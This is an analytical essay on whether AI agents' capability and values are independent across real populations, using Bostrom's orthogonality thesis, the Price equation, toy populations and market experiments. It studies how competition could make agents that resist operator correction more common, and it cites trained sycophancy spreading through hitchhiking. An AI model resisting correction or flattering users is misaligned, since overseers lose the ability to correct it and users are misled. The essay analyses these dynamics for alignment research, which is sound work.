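# Whether capability and values are statistically independent across populations of AI agents

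## Possible minds and actual populations

An AI agent is a program in which a machine-learning model chooses and carries out actions towards some end, such as repairing faulty software or booking a journey. An agent's capability is how well it does the tasks on which people compare or choose agents, whatever its goals. Its values are what it tends to pursue, protect or refuse across situations. Population-level orthogonality is the claim that capability and values are statistically independent across the agents that actually exist, so that nothing about an agent's values can be inferred from its capability. The name echoes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, an older and better-known claim about the agents that could exist. People often confuse the two claims, but an argument about which agents are possible gives very little support to a claim about how many of each kind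 there are.

### Bostrom's thesis

Bostrom (2012) argued in *The Superintelligent Will* that nearly any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with nearly any final goal. He used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. A final goal is something an agent values for its own sake. For example, an artificial mind might care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay, or about calculating decimal places of pi forever. Bostrom was arguing against the assumption that a sufficiently intelligent machine would come to share the concerns people associate with wisdom, such as benevolence or humility.

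Bostrom asked readers to picture a graph with intelligence on one axis and motivation on the other, where each point represents "a logically possible artificial agent". The graph does not include the number of agents at each point, which a census would need. In his fourth footnote, Bostrom wrote that although most combinations of goal and intelligence are logically possible, it does not follow that it would be "practically easy" to give a superintelligent agent some arbitrary or human-respecting goal, even for people who already knew how to build the intelligence.

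Bostrom also allowed some exceptions. A very unintelligent system may be unable to hold very complex motivations, because these take up memory, and an agent may need a certain amount of processing power before its motivations can guide its decisions. A mind that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Bostrom treated these as minor qualifications, and for his purpose they are, but they could matter more in a real population. If many of the agents in use are small and cheap, and small agents cannot hold complicated values, then complicated values will be more common among the capable ones for that reason alone. Intelligent agents that can modify themselves and want to be stupid would probably be very rare, though possible, because they would soon make themselves less intelligent.

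Bostrom's companion thesis, instrumental convergence, is also about possible agents. It holds that agents with very different final goals would share many intermediate ones, such as acquiring resources.

Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, words the thesis even more explicitly as an existence claim: "there exists at least one possible agent such that…". The entry separates a weak form, that the space of possible designs contains an agent with any given achievable goal, from a strong form, that such an agent need not be twisted or inefficient. The strong form has some bearing on competition, since it rules out a built-in handicap for agents with strange goals, but it leaves open which agents anyone would want to build. The thesis also doesn't require every design to suit every goal. AIXI-tl, a theoretical agent that the entry uses as an example,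 can care only about functions of its own sensory data, such as a reward signal. If every developer settled on one design with a restriction like that, the thesis would still be true of the whole space of designs, but the actual population would occupy only a small part of it.

### From what can exist to what people could build

In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Bostrom's colleague Stuart Armstrong conceded that the orthogonality thesis is false if taken literally. Some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence ("I want to be much less efficient!"), and others are so complicated that an agent would need twenty years each time it checked what its goal was. He set those goals aside and asked whether a highly intelligent agent with a given goal can exist, and then whether humans could build one if they could build AI at all.

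To argue that an efficient agent with a given goal G could exist, Armstrong imagined a designer with unlimited intelligence and resources who wants to achieve G and tries to build a machine that could run in our universe and pursue it. Anyone who thinks that no efficient agent can have G must also think that this designer would fail, and that a human society would fail even if it spent a million years on the project. Armstrong found these claims extraordinarily strong, and it is hard to disagree.

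His argument about which AIs people could build starts from the variety of human goals. People have been saints, serial killers and conceptual artists, and he reasoned that a human-level AI could hold any goal that a person has ever held. Builders could then use rewards to push an AI's goals beyond the human range, or combine several agents into one. For machines above the human level, he relied on an "Oracle", a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the world. A human-level AI with goal G could ask the Oracle what would follow from each of its options, then take the one that serves G best. Together they would form a superintelligent agent with goal G, so anyone who denies that such an agent is possible must also deny that an Oracle could be built.

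Armstrong claimed only that this makes the thesis more likely to hold for agents people could build, not that it proves it. A larger limitation here is that most of these constructions begin with somebody who wants an agent with goal G. How often G turns up then depends on how many builders want it and how often they succeed, and the argument covers neither. Armstrong himself declined to show that intelligence and goals vary freely "in any dynamical sense", and he expected the first AIs to come from a specific team whose methods would "likely focus on a narrow target in the space of goals". He added in a footnote that a niche goal would stop being niche if someone built an AI with that goal and copied it millions of times.

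### Independence across a population

In *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Cooper (2022) objects to this confusion and separates three claims: that almost any pairing of intelligence and motivation is possible, that unfriendly AI is reasonably likely, and that intelligence and motivation have almost no relationship. Cooper thinks Bostrom's and Armstrong's papers support the first claim and show almost nothing about the other two. The confusion comes partly from the word "orthogonal", which many people read as "uncorrelated". In an informal poll, 14 of 16 respondents took the thesis to imply no relationship or an extremely weak one. When Cooper reworded the question, 10 of 13 chose answers about possibility. The samples are tiny, and Cooper suspected that a comment under the second poll had swayed people, so the polls show little more than that the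 confusion exists. The EA Forum's wiki entry *Orthogonality thesis* contains both readings in consecutive sentences: that intelligence and motivation are "not mutually interdependent", and that an agent could in principle combine any level of ability with any goals.

Population-level orthogonality needs a definition that leaves no such room. Pick an agent at random from some population, and write C for its capability and V for its values. The claim is that

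P(V = v | C = c) = P(V = v)

for every set of values v and every level of capability c that occurs in the population. In words, the distribution of values is the same at every level of capability. The relation is symmetrical, so knowing an agent's values would tell an observer nothing about its capability either.

Statistical independence is a stricter condition than a correlation of zero. Suppose researchers score agents on how much risk they will accept, and find that half the weak agents are very cautious, the other half are very reckless, and the strong agents are all in the middle. The average score is the same in both groups and the correlation is zero, yet an observer who knows how capable an agent is can infer a good deal about its attitude to risk. Cooper uses the term "convergence" for one pattern of this kind, in which more intelligent agents have more predictable motivations.

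Even if every combination of capability and values is possible, the two can be far from independent in a given population. The table illustrates this with two invented populations of 1,000 agents. In each, 200 agents are highly capable and 800 are not, and 590 accept correction from their operators while the rest resist it.

| Population | Capability | Accept correction | Resist correction | Share that accepts |
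|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values depend on capability | High | 190 | 10 | 95% |
| Values depend on capability | Low | 400 | 400 | 50% |
| Values independent of capability | High | 118 | 82 | 59% |
| Values independent of capability | Low | 472 | 328 | 59% |

The first population contains all four combinations, including ten highly capable agents that resist correction, so it is consistent with Bostrom's thesis. It would be consistent even without those ten, because the thesis requires only that such an agent could exist. But capability and acceptance of correction are far from independent in this population. An observer who knows nothing about an agent should put the chance that it accepts correction at 59%, and should raise that to 95% on learning that the agent is highly capable. In the second population, learning that an agent is highly capable should not change the observer's estimate.

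Independence also doesn't determine which values are common. A population trivially satisfies the definition if every agent accepts correction, or if every agent resists it. Cooper found that some readers of Bostrom infer that a superintelligent AI will almost certainly be hostile, because intelligence and goals are independent, the space of goals is enormous, and only a tiny part of it is compatible with human existence. This inference also assumes that goals are spread more or less evenly across the whole space. Independence does not imply that, and Armstrong's remark about narrow targets is a reason to doubt it.

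Cooper makes a slip in the other direction, I think a revealing one for how easily these claims blur.

Bostrom wrote that it would be easier to create an AI with simple goals than one with human-like values, and Cooper interpreted this as a claim that intelligence and goals are fairly strongly related. But if simple goals are easier to build by the same margin at every level of capability, they will just be more common at every level, and capability and goals will still be statistically independent. They become dependent only if the margin changes as capability rises.

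A more recent LessWrong essay, *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, uses a similar pair of terms. "Logical orthogonality" means that a brilliant paperclip maximiser exists somewhere in the space of possible minds, and "empirical orthogonality" means that such arbitrary goals remain a plausible result of real training, selection and competition. Empirical orthogonality concerns the outcome of a process. It differs from population-level orthogonality, which describes a population at one time, because a process could favour certain values while leaving them equally common among strong and weak agents.

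### What counts as a member of the population

The definition refers to "the agents that actually exist", which one could count in several ways. One could count only base models, the large models that developers train from scratch, or also include derived models, which other people make by altering a base model. One could instead count running agents, the separate copies at work at a given moment.

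Derived models are by far the best documented. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) assembles family trees from 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models. A child model may be a fine-tune (the parent after further training on chosen data), an adapter (a small set of added weights), a quantization (the parent's weights at lower numerical precision) or a merge of several parents. One tree begins with an IBM Granite 3.1 model and contains 147 models over five generations. This tree counts as one member of a population of base models, but as 147 members of a population that includes derived models.

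Running agents are harder to count. *How to Count AIs*, a law article, points out that AIs can copy, split and merge, and that what looks like a single agent is often an ensemble of instances running on several models. Kulveit's *The Pando Problem* attributes much of the difficulty to assumptions about individuality that people carry over from human life. Bostrom had already suggested that a population of advanced software agents might resemble a "functional soup", in which it could make more sense to identify individuals by their final values than by their bodies or memories. Under that definition, an agent whose final values change becomes a different agent.

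What counts as a successor depends on the unit. A running agent's successor is another copy or a further deployment, and can be identical to it. A derived model starts with its parent's weights and then changes. A new base model may inherit no weights from the developer's previous one, but it can still inherit from it through data. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026) reports that the training pipelines that shape the behaviour of leading models rely mostly on synthetic data, over 98% in documented cases.

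Whether capability and values are independent can depend on whether we count base models or running agents. Suppose there are four base models, one for each combination of high or low capability with accepting or resisting correction. Across these four, values are independent of capability. If customers then run 900 copies of the capable model that accepts correction and 100 copies of each of the others, 90% of the capable agents accept correction, compared with 50% of the less capable ones. Capability and values are now correlated even though no model has changed, so a finding about base models may not hold for the agents people deal with.

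### Variation, inheritance and fitness

Three ideas from evolutionary biology help to describe how such a population changes. The first is variation. Competition can favour one value over another only if the agents hold different values.

Inheritance means that successors tend to resemble the agents they come from. Laufer and colleagues found that models in the same family resemble one another more than random pairs do, but that two fine-tunes of the same parent are, on average, more alike than a parent and its child. This can happen when developers keep changing models in the same direction, for instance from many languages towards English alone, so that the children differ from the parent in the same ways. The traits in that study came from descriptive records such as licences, languages and tasks. Gilestro tested the inheritance of capabilities. Neither study measured whether values pass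 from parent to child, and values may be inherited less faithfully than licences or skills.

Fitness is the number of successors, copies or deployments an agent leaves relative to others. In the Granite tree, only two of the base model's eighteen children had children of their own when the researchers took their snapshot. Greater capability may explain a difference like that, but so may a lower price, a convenient licence or luck. An agent's values may also affect its fitness, for example if customers avoid agents that refuse too many requests. The Price equation, an identity from evolutionary biology, relates these differences in fitness to the change in a population's average trait.

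Erosion arguments hold that competition gradually removes human-friendly values from the agents in power. If competition rewards capability, these arguments depend partly on whether more capable agents tend to have different values from less capable ones. That question is about actual populations, so arguments about possible minds cannot settle it.

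## When selection changes a population's values

Competition that rewards only capability can change which values are common, depending on how capability and values are related in the population. Values can also shift through their own effect on success, if they make a difference among equally capable agents. In *Selection and Covariance*, Price (1970) derived an equation that helps separate these influences. He was working on gene frequencies, but he pointed out that the same mathematics applies to selection outside genetics, and the derivation doesn't require the population to be alive.

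### The Price equation

Each agent has a score, v, for the value being studied, and v̄ is the population's average score. For a yes-or-no value, such as whether an agent accepts correction from its operators, v is 1 for agents that hold the value and 0 for the rest, so v̄ is the share of agents that hold it. For a value that varies by degree, such as how much risk an agent will take, v can be any number.

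Each agent leaves some number of successors, w, which is its fitness, and w̄ is the average of w across the population. Write v′ for the average score of an agent's successors, and Δv for the difference v′ − v between the successors and the agent they came from. E(…) means the average over the original agents. An agent with many successors counts for more in the next population, so the new average is

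v̄′ = E(wv′)/w̄

Replacing v′ with v + Δv gives

v̄′ = E(wv)/w̄ + E(wΔv)/w̄

The covariance of fitness and the value, Cov(w, v), is E(wv) − w̄v̄. It is positive if agents with higher scores tend to leave more successors, and negative if they tend to leave fewer. Subtracting v̄ from both sides therefore gives the Price equation:

Δv̄ = Cov(w, v)/w̄ + E(wΔv)/w̄

Here Δv̄ is the change in the population's average score. Cov(w, v)/w̄ is the selection term, the change that comes from some agents leaving more successors than others. E(wΔv)/w̄ is the transmission term, the change that comes from successors differing from their parents. If developers fine-tune each new model to be more cautious than the last, the transmission term raises average caution even when every model leaves the same number of successors.

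Price used students as his non-genetic example. Suppose a student's chance of passing a course depends on IQ. If nobody's IQ changes during the course, the covariance alone gives the difference in mean IQ between the students who enter and those who complete it. If the course changes IQ, the difference also includes the transmission term.

Gardner (2020) explains in *Price's equation made clear* that the selection term can also be written as the slope of the best-fitting straight line of fitness against the trait, multiplied by the variance of the trait. Selection therefore needs both a nonzero slope and variation in the trait. The product of slope and variance is correct even if the line fits the individual points badly. Gardner notes that the equation is often misunderstood as assuming that fitness follows a straight line.

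### The direct and indirect parts of selection

The selection term depends on the total association between a value and fitness. To see where capability comes in, write fitness as

w = a + b·c + d·v + error

where c is an agent's capability score and a is a constant. The coefficient b is the number of extra successors that go with one more unit of capability among agents with the same value score, and d is the number that go with one more unit of the value among equally capable agents. The error is everything else, including price, licence and luck. If researchers estimate a, b and d by least squares, the standard method of fitting such an equation, the errors will be uncorrelated with both capability and the value. The constant has no covariance with anything, so taking the covariance of each side with v leaves

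Cov(w, v) = b·Cov(c, v) + d·Var(v)

The indirect part, b·Cov(c, v), is the change in values that comes from rewarding capability, because more capable agents tend to have more (or less) of the value. The direct part, d·Var(v), comes from the value's own association with success. Var(v), the variance of the value, measures how much agents differ in it.

If capability and values are independent, Cov(c, v) is zero and the indirect part disappears, however strongly competition rewards capability. The direct part remains, so in a population whose agents differ in their values, selection leaves those values unchanged only if d is also zero. Showing that capable agents are no more or less benevolent than others therefore does not rule out direct selection on benevolence.

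This way of splitting selection comes from Lande and Arnold (1983), *The Measurement of Selection on Correlated Characters*. Before then, biologists in the field usually measured selection one trait at a time, according to Svensson (2023), *Phenotypic selection in natural populations*. Lande and Arnold put several traits into one regression and used each trait's coefficient to measure the direct selection on it. They tested this by comparing living and dead bugs that a storm had left on the shores of Lake Michigan. With the other measured traits held equal, an increase of one standard deviation in wing length went with a 74% fall in relative fitness (a coefficient of −0.74), and the same increase in thorax size went with a 58% rise (+0.58).

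Most of the finches on Daphne Major, in the Galápagos, died in a drought in 1977, and the survivors were larger than the original population on every trait researchers had measured. CSHL Press' *Selection on Multiple Traits*, a textbook note, explains that a regression found direct selection for heavier birds and deeper beaks but no evidence of any for longer beaks. Beak length may have increased only because birds with deep beaks tended to have long ones too. Someone who looked only at beak length would have seen a strong association with survival and might have concluded that longer beaks helped the birds survive.

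Stinchcombe, Simonsen and Blows (2014) compare the two approaches. The covariance between a trait and fitness gives the total effect of selection but cannot separate its direct and indirect parts. Regression coefficients can separate them, but only for measured traits. To estimate d for AI agents, researchers would therefore need capability and values scores for the same models, as well as records of which models succeed.

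*A Mathematical Theory of Value* (2026) reaches a similar condition by applying Price's equation to a fleet of AI agents with different goals, whose shares of resources grow at different rates. Selection moves the fleet's average goal by the spread of goals multiplied by the slope of growth with respect to goals. The paper concludes that the average stays on target only if the environment rewards exactly the target, all the agents have the same goal, or control over them is infinitely strong. The average would also stay on target if goals varied only in ways that don't affect growth. The model has no separate measure of capability, so if capable agents tend to have unusual goals, the slope will include capability's effect on growth as if it were an effect of the goals.

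In the model, an operator also keeps pulling each agent's goal back towards the target. In Price's terms, this correction is part of transmission. The average goal settles where selection and correction balance. Its distance from the target is then the rate at which selection moves it, divided by the fraction of the gap that correction closes per unit of time. If selection moves the average by 2 points per unit of time and correction closes a fifth of the gap in the same time, the average will settle about 10 points off target. Correction can therefore hold a population near a target while selection continues to push it away.

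The same value can have a positive or negative d under different conditions. In the model of *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), serving humans reduces an AI's reproduction in normal times, but humans can offset this by rewarding the AIs that serve them and restoring those AIs first after a disaster. If aligned and self-directed AIs get the same rewards and help, alignment only reduces reproduction, so d is negative. It can be positive if humans direct their rewards well enough.

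### An example with 1,000 agents

Suppose that in a population of 1,000 agents, 500 are highly capable and 600 accept correction. Each highly capable agent leaves two successors and each of the others leaves one. Successors are exact copies, so the transmission term is zero. The table gives the result of one round of selection in three cases.

| Case | Capable agents that accept correction | Other agents that accept correction | Successors that accept correction | New share |
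|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of capability, no cost | 300 of 500 | 300 of 500 | 900 of 1,500 | 60% |
| Rarer among capable agents, no cost | 200 of 500 | 400 of 500 | 800 of 1,500 | 53.3% |
| Independent of capability, 10% cost | 300 of 500 | 300 of 500 | 810 of 1,410 | 57.4% |

When acceptance of correction is independent of capability and has no effect on fitness, the share of agents that accept correction stays at 60%, even though two thirds of the population is now highly capable.

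In the next case, capable agents leave two successors and the others leave one, whether or not they accept correction. The share that accepts correction still falls from 60% to 53.3%. If c is 1 for capable agents and 0 for the others, Cov(c, v) is 0.2 − (0.5 × 0.6), or −0.1. The coefficient b is 1, because capable agents leave one more successor than the others, and average fitness is 1.5. The change is therefore −0.1/1.5, a fall of 6.7 percentage points, and all of it is indirect.

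In the last case, the value is again independent of capability, but agents that accept correction leave 10% fewer successors than equally capable agents that do not. Capable agents that accept correction leave 1.8 successors instead of 2, and less capable ones leave 0.9 instead of 1. The average loss is 0.15 of a successor, so d = −0.15. The variance of a value that 60% of agents hold is 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24, and average fitness is now 1.41. The share of agents that accept correction therefore changes by −0.15 × 0.24/1.41, a fall of about 2.6 percentage points, even though the value is independent of capability.

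The direct and indirect parts can also cancel out. In the case where acceptance is rarer among capable agents, the share of agents that accept correction would stay at 60% if those agents left about 31% more successors than others of the same capability. A stable average is therefore poor evidence that capability and values are independent, or that the value is neutral.

### Unrewarded traits in language models

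Two recent experiments have produced indirect selection in language models. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes small markets in which 20 agents answered arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a task. In one market, agents earned a fixed fee for any answer, right or wrong, and paid for every token (roughly, a piece of a word) they produced. Copies of the most profitable agents, with slightly rewritten prompts, replaced agents that went bankrupt.

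Payment in this market did not depend on accuracy, but accuracy fell from 37% to 10% over the 25 rounds, while average token use roughly halved. Across all 1,751 agents in the study, the correlation between token use and accuracy was 0.82. Capability declined here because of its association with token use, so the experiment is not evidence about values. But it does show the indirect effect described by the equation in a population of AI agents, none of which had information about the payment rule or received any feedback.

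Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a version without selection, removing two agents at random each round. This helps to separate the selection term from the transmission term, because any steady trend should come from the rewriting of prompts. Accuracy rose from 38% to 67%, but with only ten runs the rise was not statistically significant. If the trend is real, rewriting tended to make agents more accurate, and selection in the token market had to overcome that effect.

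Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, applied the Price equation inside a single model. Their population is the set of possible prompt-answer pairs. A pair's fitness is its probability after a step of reinforcement learning (training that rewards good answers) divided by its probability before. In a toy version with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each, they gave some answers a trait that was correlated with quality but played no part in the reward. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. When no answer had the trait, it could not spread, as the equation implies for a trait with zero variance.

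They then trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a hint, an answer suggested by another person, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. Models whose training hints were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint in a later test. The Price equation closely tracked this growth in what the paper calls sycophancy.

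This association arose because following hints that are usually right helped the models get the right answers, and so succeed in training. The same could happen with a value. If conscientious agents check their work more carefully, conscientiousness will make them more capable, and competition on capability will favour it. Among equally capable agents, conscientiousness might make no further difference, in which case d would be zero and the whole effect would be indirect. Svensson describes the equivalent in animals, where body shape may affect survival only through performance, such as how fast an animal feeds.

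Whether training counts as selection also depends on the unit being counted. Soubki and colleagues treat training as selection among answers, but in a population of models the same training is a change between a parent and its successor, so it belongs to the transmission term.

### When a correlation of zero is not enough

If fitness rises linearly with capability, a correlation of zero between capability and values has the same effect on the indirect part as independence. This is not true in general, even though the formula for the indirect part contains only a covariance.

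Suppose an agent's fitness is e^c, where c is its capability, so each extra unit of capability multiplies its number of successors by about 2.72. Something like this could happen in a market where most customers choose the best few agents. Half the population holds some value. Capability is normally distributed with mean 0 in both halves, but its variance is 2 among agents that hold the value and 1 among the rest. The value might come from an experimental training method that sometimes works very well and sometimes fails.

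Capability and the value are uncorrelated here because the two groups are equally capable on average. When c follows a bell curve centred on 0, the average of e^c is e raised to half the variance, which is about 1.65 for the less variable group and 2.72 for the more variable one. The more variable group has more failures, but its best agents leave more than enough successors to make up for them. After one round, the share of agents that hold the value rises from 50% to about 62%.

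Selection on capability would not have changed the population's average for a value that was independent of capability. If expected fitness depends only on capability, through any function f(c), the selection term is Cov(f(c), v)/w̄, which is zero for every f when capability c and the value v are independent. Zero correlation between c and v guarantees this only when f is linear.

The example also makes d harder to interpret. In this population, two equally capable agents have the same expected number of successors whether or not they hold the value, so the value is selectively neutral. A straight-line regression would still give a positive d, because it would show no covariance between capability and the value and so attribute the whole change to the value itself. The error comes from fitting a straight line to a curved relationship. Anyone estimating d from real agents would have to check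 the shape of the relationship first, and comparing average values at each level of capability would be safer than quoting a single correlation.

### Chance associations among few lineages

So far, independence has described the agents in a population, but it could also describe the process that produces them. Suppose several developers each build a base model and choose its values in a way that is unrelated to how capable it turns out to be. Capability and values are then independent in the process, but they may still be dependent in the resulting population.

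Among n lineages produced in this way, the correlation between capability and a value averages zero, with a standard deviation of about 1/√(n−1). That is 0.5 for five lineages, 0.25 for 17 and 0.1 for 101. If both traits follow bell curves, the correlation among five lineages has roughly a 39% chance of being above 0.5 or below −0.5.

These correlations are large enough to matter here. In the 1,000-agent example, a correlation of about −0.41 lowered acceptance of correction from 60% to 53.3% in one round. Among five lineages, a correlation of that size would not be unusual, even if no developer had done anything to cause it. When a neutral trait spreads because it is associated with a favoured one in this way, biologists call it genetic hitchhiking.

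Counting more models does not help if they descend from the same few ancestors. A thousand fine-tunes of five base models may provide little more than five independent pairings of capability with values, to the extent that they keep the base models' traits. In Pilgrim and colleagues' markets, agents in the same run became similar through shared ancestry, so for their main tests they counted each run as one observation. This left them with ten observations per condition instead of hundreds.

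Luck can also affect fitness, when some lineages leave more successors than others for reasons unrelated to their traits. If fitness is measured by the actual number of successors, the selection term includes this luck. Gardner notes that biologists often use expected fitness instead, to leave chance out. Over many generations this luck produces drift, which is different from the chance pairing of traits at the start.

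### Describing one change and predicting the next

The Price equation defines selection and transmission and shows how they add up. Critics have compared it to a footballer's answer that a team wins by scoring more goals than its opponents. Gardner accepts that the equation makes no prediction, but replies that someone new to football needs exactly that answer. To forecast how a population will change, one would also need to know what determines the covariances and whether they will last.

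*Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* makes the same point about songs that people learn from one another. Once researchers know who influenced whom, the equation restates the change that has already happened, but the covariances may differ in the next cultural generation. *A stochastic version of the Price equation* shows that the equation can predict later generations without further assumptions about the mix of types if the population has only two types, because the average then determines the whole distribution. The 1,000-agent example has four types, so an observer who knows only that 53.3% of agents accept correction cannot work out how many of the capable ones do.

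The difference becomes clear if the example runs for more rounds, with the same fitnesses and exact copying.

| Rounds of selection | Share accepting correction: rarer among capable agents, no cost | Share accepting correction: independent, 10% cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 53.3% | 57.4% |
| 2 | 48.0% | 54.9% |
| 3 | 44.4% | 52.2% |
| 8 | 40.2% | 39.2% |
| 20 | 40.0% | 15.4% |

The share of agents that accept correction falls by 6.7 points in the first round, then declines more slowly and levels off at 40%, which was the share among highly capable agents from the beginning. At the initial rate, it would have reached zero after nine rounds. The decline stops because, once nearly every agent is highly capable, competition has almost no variation in capability to act on. Direct selection against accepting correction has a smaller effect at first but no such floor, and by the eighth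 round it has reduced the share by more.

This stopping point depends on no agent ever becoming more capable than the best in the original population. If developers keep producing better agents, and each improvement tends to come with less acceptance of correction, the indirect part will start again each time. A forecaster would need to judge whether that association is likely to continue.

The coefficients can also change, because they depend on the circumstances of selection as much as on the agents. Pilgrim and colleagues ran another market in which tokens were free and wrong answers were fined. Accuracy started at 37% in both markets, but it rose to 94% in this one and fell to 10% in the token market. An estimate of how accuracy affects success in one market would have been useless in the other. Selection can even undo independence. If a value reduces the number of successors by a larger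 proportion for capable agents than for the others, it will become rarer among capable agents than among the others, and an indirect part will appear in the following round.

Frank (2026) stresses in *Causal attribution by the chain rule* that a regression of this kind is only a description until someone adds assumptions about what would happen if one factor changed and the others stayed the same. Suppose that companies with large sales teams also build agents that refuse more requests. A regression that leaves out sales teams will give refusal a positive d, even if customers dislike it. According to Svensson, the biologists Mitchell-Olds and Shaw recommended treating such coefficients only as provisional hypotheses until an experiment has tested them.

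Malte Andersson ran one such experiment on long-tailed widowbirds. Males with long tails might mate more often because females prefer long tails, or because healthy males both grow long tails and attract mates for other reasons. Andersson cut the tails of some males and glued extra feathers to others, and found that lengthening a male's tail increased his mating success. The paper on trait hitchhiking uses the same bird as an example of a trait that does not itself cause success, which fits poorly with this result. The equivalent for AI agents would be to change one value in some copies of a model, check that their capability had stayed the same, and see which version people chose to deploy.

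## Whether values affect success among equally capable agents

There is a serious argument that d, the number of extra successors associated with a value among equally capable agents, should be close to zero for many values, at least when the agents are very capable. Its first premise is that agents with different final goals often need the same things.

### The same means for different ends

Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis covers five intermediate aims: staying in existence, keeping one's final goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. An agent that wants to calculate pi needs computers and energy, and so does one that wants to cure diseases. Even modest goals could lead to unlimited acquisition. An agent that wanted to make exactly 32 paperclips could keep using resources to check its count, as long as it had no better use for them.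 An agent that cared only about its home planet could use distant matter to build defences around the planet.

Even an impatient agent, which cares little about resources that arrive in a hundred million years, might keep expanding. Bostrom argues in a footnote that it would care just as little about the resources needed to send a probe at that distant date, so expansion would never stop being worthwhile. This argument holds if each probe returns resources soon after it is sent. If a probe takes thousands of years to return more resources than it used, a very impatient agent may never send one.

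The thesis is about what agents would try to get, and two agents can both want resources while only one is willing to steal. Bostrom was also thinking mainly of a single superintelligence with no serious rivals. He warned that the possible presence of other powerful agents complicates his examples in ways "we do not currently fully comprehend". For values to have no effect on success, agents with different goals would also have to be equally good at getting resources when they compete with one another.

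### Copying a competitor's strategy

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano named this further claim in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The assumption is that any good plan for shaping the long-run future towards one goal can be turned into a similarly good plan for acquiring flexible influence, meaning resources and power that the holder can later use for any purpose. If so, agents with good values would have no inherent disadvantage, because they could copy whatever works for other agents. Christiano was interested in how the assumption might fail, and did not present it as a law.

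The term "strategy-stealing" comes from a proof in game theory. In noughts and crosses, where an extra mark on the board never hurts, the second player cannot have a strategy that guarantees a win. If she did, the first player could put a mark anywhere, ignore it, and then use her strategy himself. Both players would be certain to win, which is impossible. The proof only works if the game is symmetrical, so that both players can use the same strategies. It also doesn't identify the strategy, whereas an agent in a real market would have to discover a rival's strategy and be able to carry it out.

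Suppose 100 equally capable agents start with equal resources, and 99 of them are benevolent while one wants paperclips. If they all compete in the same way, each can expect to end up with 1% of the total, so the benevolent agents together keep about 99%. Expected fitness is the same for every agent, and d is zero. If 99 of the agents wanted paperclips instead, those agents would keep about 99% for the same reason.

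To copy a rival in this way, an agent has to put off acting on its values. Suppose that two agents start with equal resources and each earn 10% a year on them, but one gives a tenth of its income to people in need. Its resources grow by 9% a year while its rival's grow by 10%, so its share of their combined resources falls from half to about 29% after 100 years and 1% after 500. If it had waited until the competition was over before giving anything away, it would have kept its half. Strategy-stealing therefore protects values that an agent can act on later, but it does much less to protect honesty, which affects how an agent behaves while it is competing.

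An agent that accepts correction is also exposed to its operators' mistakes during the competition. They may veto a strategy because it is too subtle for them to follow, while a rival that answers to nobody can use it. The operators could reduce this disadvantage by asking the agent to gain resources that they will control and letting it judge which resources are worth having. But they would then be relying on judgments they can't check, and any mistaken correction could still set the agent back.

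### Happiness at a small cost in speed

Carl Shulman (2012), in *Spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading*, estimated how small the handicap could be in an extreme case. He imagined two civilisations that start colonising an empty universe at about the same time, using self-replicating probes guided by AI. The Eudaimonians want to fill it with people leading happy lives, while the Locusts only want to expand as fast as possible. Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians could expand almost as fast as the Locusts, and begin creating happy lives once they had reached the most distant accessible galaxies.

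The Eudaimonian probes would have to carry an instruction to do this. They would already carry an AI, star maps and a vast store of engineering knowledge, so the instruction might add only a billionth to their data. Data storage might be a small part of a probe's mass, so Shulman suggested that the instruction might slow the probe by only a trillionth. By the time the Locusts had travelled ten billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light year behind. Meteorite impacts and the uneven spacing of stars would make far more difference.

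Even this handicap would eventually be disastrous in an endless universe. Over a trillion trillion light years, the gap would grow to a trillion light years, and the Locusts would surround their slower rivals. But distant galaxies are receding so fast that only those within a few billion light years are reachable. The value is therefore a slight disadvantage in this example, and it survives because selection has too little time to remove it.

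Shulman also assumed that probes would copy their instructions almost perfectly. Digital systems can compare spare copies and use error-correcting codes, which makes lasting copying errors far rarer than mutations in living things. Commenters on the post added further conditions. The colonists must be patient enough to compete as hard as everyone else until it no longer matters, they must be able to defend their holdings without using too many resources, and somebody must want to build such probes. Shulman replied to the point about patience that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human who has it.

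### Where copying fails

Some races make everyone worse off without favouring anyone's values. Suppose every agent spends half its resources on weapons because its rivals are doing the same. Each has half as much left, but their relative shares are unchanged, so the selection term is zero. They would all be better off with a credible agreement to disarm, and an agent that wants paperclips has as much reason to sign as one that wants happy people. Coordination could solve this problem, at least in principle, but not cases in which some agents have an advantage because of what they value.

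Locusts are the clearest case, because they have no reason to agree to slow down. Suppose that burning a galaxy gets a civilisation to the next one 1% sooner. Anyone who wanted the galaxy for something else, even to make paperclips, would at some point refuse to burn it. The Locusts would never refuse, and the others could match their speed only by destroying what they were competing for. Shulman replies that the Eudaimonians would also burn resources early on, when a little extra speed wins many more galaxies, and would stop as the universe filled up. The Locusts would then gain an advantage mainly at the end, when there was little left to win.

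How much the Locusts could gain also depends on whether agents can hold the places they reach. Distances in space are so great that an attacker might have to use far more resources than a defender who got there first. If so, the Locusts would keep only the places they reached first and could take little from their neighbours.

But the most efficient structures for using a star's energy may be too large to dodge an attack, and safer ones would waste more of the energy. An agent might also be able to start a chain reaction that destroyed a whole region without capturing any of it, and then a defence against theft would not help, even if it took few resources. These possibilities depend on weapons that nobody has built, so it seems too early to be confident either way.

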